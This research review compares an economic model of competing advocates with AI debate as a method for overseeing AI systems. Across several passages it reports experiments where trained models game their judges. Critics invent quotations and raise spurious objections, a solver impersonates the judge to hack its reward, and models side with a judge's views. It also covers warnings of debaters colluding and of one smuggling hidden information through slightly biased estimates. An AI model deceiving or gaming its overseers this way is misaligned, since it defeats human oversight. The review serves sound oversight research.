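The advocates model and AI debate are most alike in what they reward. In both, an agent's reward depends on the verdict, whatever evidence led to it. Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker pays this way because a contract cannot describe good evidence in advance. A developer of AI systems does so for want of an answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a developer who had the right answers would train on them directly. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

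Their experiment also shows how partisan such a reward can make an agent. One copy of a language model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic received less reward the more the judge favoured the solution. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, and others to make the strongest case against any solution. After training, both kinds of critic attacked the solutions they saw, and they quibbled over the wording of the problem when they had no better objection.

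### Scarce effort and scarce understanding

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, evidence takes effort to find but is easy to read, so the advocates never have to break a dispute into simpler parts for the judge. The theory of AI debate assumes the opposite, because the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can carry out only quick checks. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One system claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge understands neither statement, so the systems have to keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns a single inference simple enough for the judge to check.

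Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If one system opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may have no true reply that persuades the judge. The researchers expected debate to succeed above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether people reach it.

AI debate still requires effort, because training takes computing time. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy with debate than with a single model, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. So Dewatripont and Tirole's claim that two agents can be cheaper than one does not obviously carry over. Debate may instead save the judge's time. When Michael and colleagues compared human debates with consultancies, the debates were 68 per cent as long and used 61 per cent as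 much quoted evidence.

### Evidence that a debater can invent

Advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model can hide evidence but cannot forge it, whereas an AI debater can write anything. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate needs some hard evidence, meaning evidence that debaters cannot forge. Two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Experimenters have often supplied hard evidence by letting debaters quote from a text the judge cannot see, while software confirms that each quotation is genuine. A debater can still misrepresent what a quotation means.

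Kenton and colleagues saw what can happen without such a check when they weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the solution in front of it. Giving the solver a turn to reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. An opponent can therefore make up for some of the missing protection against forgery, though the solver also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

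Heckett and Conitzer study an intermediate case, in which a debater can make a false claim but the judge will catch it. In their minimum-wage example, the politician checks every historical example, and an economist who submits a false one loses at once. Suppose 32 examples support one side and eight support the other. The politician could publish a random ranking of all sets of four examples and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong economist wins about one time in 500. If each submitted a single example, the wrong one would win one time in five.

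This rule works only if both economists look through all their sets for the best one, which takes no effort in the model. If searching took effort, the politician would again have to ask whether the prize was worth it to them. Heckett and Conitzer also found that rules which never pick the wrong side are hard to find. Even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

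### Sides and the middle decision

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates argue for assigned sides, whereas the two systems in the 2018 debate proposal choose what to argue for and may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues counted this as an advantage because "no one is forced to lie" and the training does not explicitly reward deception. This freedom also weakens the economic model's central guarantee that somebody is always looking for evidence on the other side. If both systems give the same wrong answer, either could win by switching, but only if it detects the mistake and can explain it to the judge.

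AI debaters that can choose a side do not necessarily choose the one they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded the stances of four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They then described a judge who leaned the other way and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side, even though they were more persuasive when defending their own. None of them had been trained on debates, so the result is weak evidence of what they would choose after training on many wins and losses.

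The status quo corresponds only loosely to an admission of ignorance in AI debate, because a system can win by admitting ignorance, while neither advocate wins when the status quo is kept. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. In the holiday example, one system might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and its opponent could win by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues also saw a danger that the best strategy would be to argue that nobody can ever know anything.

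Dewatripont and Tirole's case against a neutral investigator depends on conflicting evidence leading to the middle decision. Most debate experiments make the judge choose between two answers, so they have no middle decision and no obvious way to reproduce the investigator's dilemma.

### What a zero-sum reward does to the incentive to search

In the basic advocates model, neither advocate is paid when the decision is the status quo, but a zero-sum reward does not allow this. The calculation below, which is in neither paper, uses the economic model's assumptions to check whether advocates still have an incentive to search when the reward is zero-sum.

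Suppose that the winner receives w and the loser nothing, and that each receives w/2 at the status quo. An advocate's search succeeds with probability x, and the opponent finds evidence with probability y, which is zero if the opponent is idle. An advocate who does not search receives w/2 unless the opponent finds something, which is worth (1 − y)w/2 on average. An advocate who searches can expect (1 + x − y)w/2. The difference is

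xw/2,

whatever the opponent does. A find is always worth half the prize, because it turns either a draw into a win or a loss into a draw.

Both advocates will therefore search if w is at least 2K/x, where K is the cost of a search. A large enough prize satisfies this condition at any x, including values above one half, where no pay would persuade a neutral investigator to search both sides. But the decision-maker now pays out the whole prize every time, even when neither advocate has found anything. With K = 1, the expected costs are:

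| x | Neutral investigator | Two advocates, unpaid at the status quo | Two advocates, zero-sum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | No pay is enough | 2 | 4 |

At x = 0.25, each advocate expects to receive 4 and spends 1, leaving a rent of 3. An employer paying real money would prefer the neutral investigator until x reached about 0.38. In AI training, the reward is only a number that guides changes to the model. The developer can remove the rent without changing the incentive by subtracting w/2 from every score, so that a win counts for w/2, a draw for 0 and a loss for −w/2.

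Zero-sum rewards also suit a debate with several turns. In the earlier example, the cheapest contract when advocates can search twice pays 12K for a win and 6K for the status quo, which fits the zero-sum pattern. A side that has fallen behind still has a reason to look for a reply, and to appeal if the judge wrongly declares the other side the winner.

Kenton and colleagues used a reward of this kind. Their judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver received the share of votes in its favour and the critic received the rest, so each received half when the votes split evenly. In preliminary trials that permitted draws, debate did no better than training a single model, which one would not predict from the calculation alone.

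The calculation assumes that the debaters know how the judge will respond to evidence. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), by Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, the debaters have to work this out from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found that occasional wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage. If the debaters would learn after d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes to the order of d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes grows roughly in line with k.

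The calculation also assumes that the debaters care only about winning. When the total reward is fixed, such debaters gain nothing by colluding. But systems that shared some other aim might benefit from it, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems could work together to deceive the judge.

A debater can even pursue another aim without changing the verdict. A system that honestly recommends Bali might have a dozen true points that would win the debate, and choose the ones that also advertise a particular airline. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal version of this problem. One debater makes a series of numerical estimates, and the other can challenge any that are too far off. Because the judge tolerates small errors, the first debater can bias every estimate slightly and still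 win. Over many rounds, these biases can convey a good deal of information about something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent check for errors that persist from round to round, which limits how much the debater can convey this way but gives the judge more work.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Michael and colleagues gave the first clear evidence that debate helps on a realistic task. The debaters were humans, mostly from New York University's debating team, who had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. They argued for opposite answers to a hard question about the story and could show the judge short, verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy.

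The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of the consultancies that the judge got wrong. The honest debater had missed an argument or a quotation in 46 per cent of the debates that the judge got wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore expected more skilful experts to make debate better and consultancy worse. When they replaced the human experts with GPT-4, they found no difference between the two methods, possibly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

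Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a much larger test with language models in every role, covering nine sets of questions. When the experimenters assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on all nine. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. On mathematics, logic and other questions where nobody had hidden information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

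The 2024 experiments also let the models choose their sides, building on a proposal by Roger (2024) in *Open consultancy*. Roger argued that even an untrustworthy AI system can safely choose its own answer, provided it is trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. In the experiments, a lone consultant who chose the wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one who chose the right answer. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

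These comparisons do not test Dewatripont and Tirole's result, because a consultant with an assigned answer is a lone advocate. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because the assigned answer is so often wrong. A consultant who chooses freely is closer to a neutral investigator, but still presents only one case. To test the 1999 result, an experimenter would have to ask a single system for evidence on both sides, reward it according to the verdict, and compare it with two systems arguing opposite sides.

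### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Human judges have continued to benefit from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 percentage points, while a consultant lowered it by 1.3. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. Accuracy was higher with a weighted vote among several judges,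 rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Results with AI judges are less consistent. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance.

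*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but Dewatripont and Tirole also needed the second condition, a decision-maker who reads the evidence correctly.

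All these experiments used debate to help a judge, but did not train the debaters on the verdicts. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues did, as the original proposal called for. A single model trained to satisfy the judge soon learned to cheat by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic present, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the single model, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between the single model and that result.

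The success depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues now think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They mention a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

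Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic that was closer to a neutral investigator. Using the answer key, they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly. The same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, so the hard part was convincing the judge. The critic's reward depended on the truth, which Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker cannot observe. AI debate therefore still lacks a test that compares advocates with a neutral investigator when rewards are based on the judge's decision.
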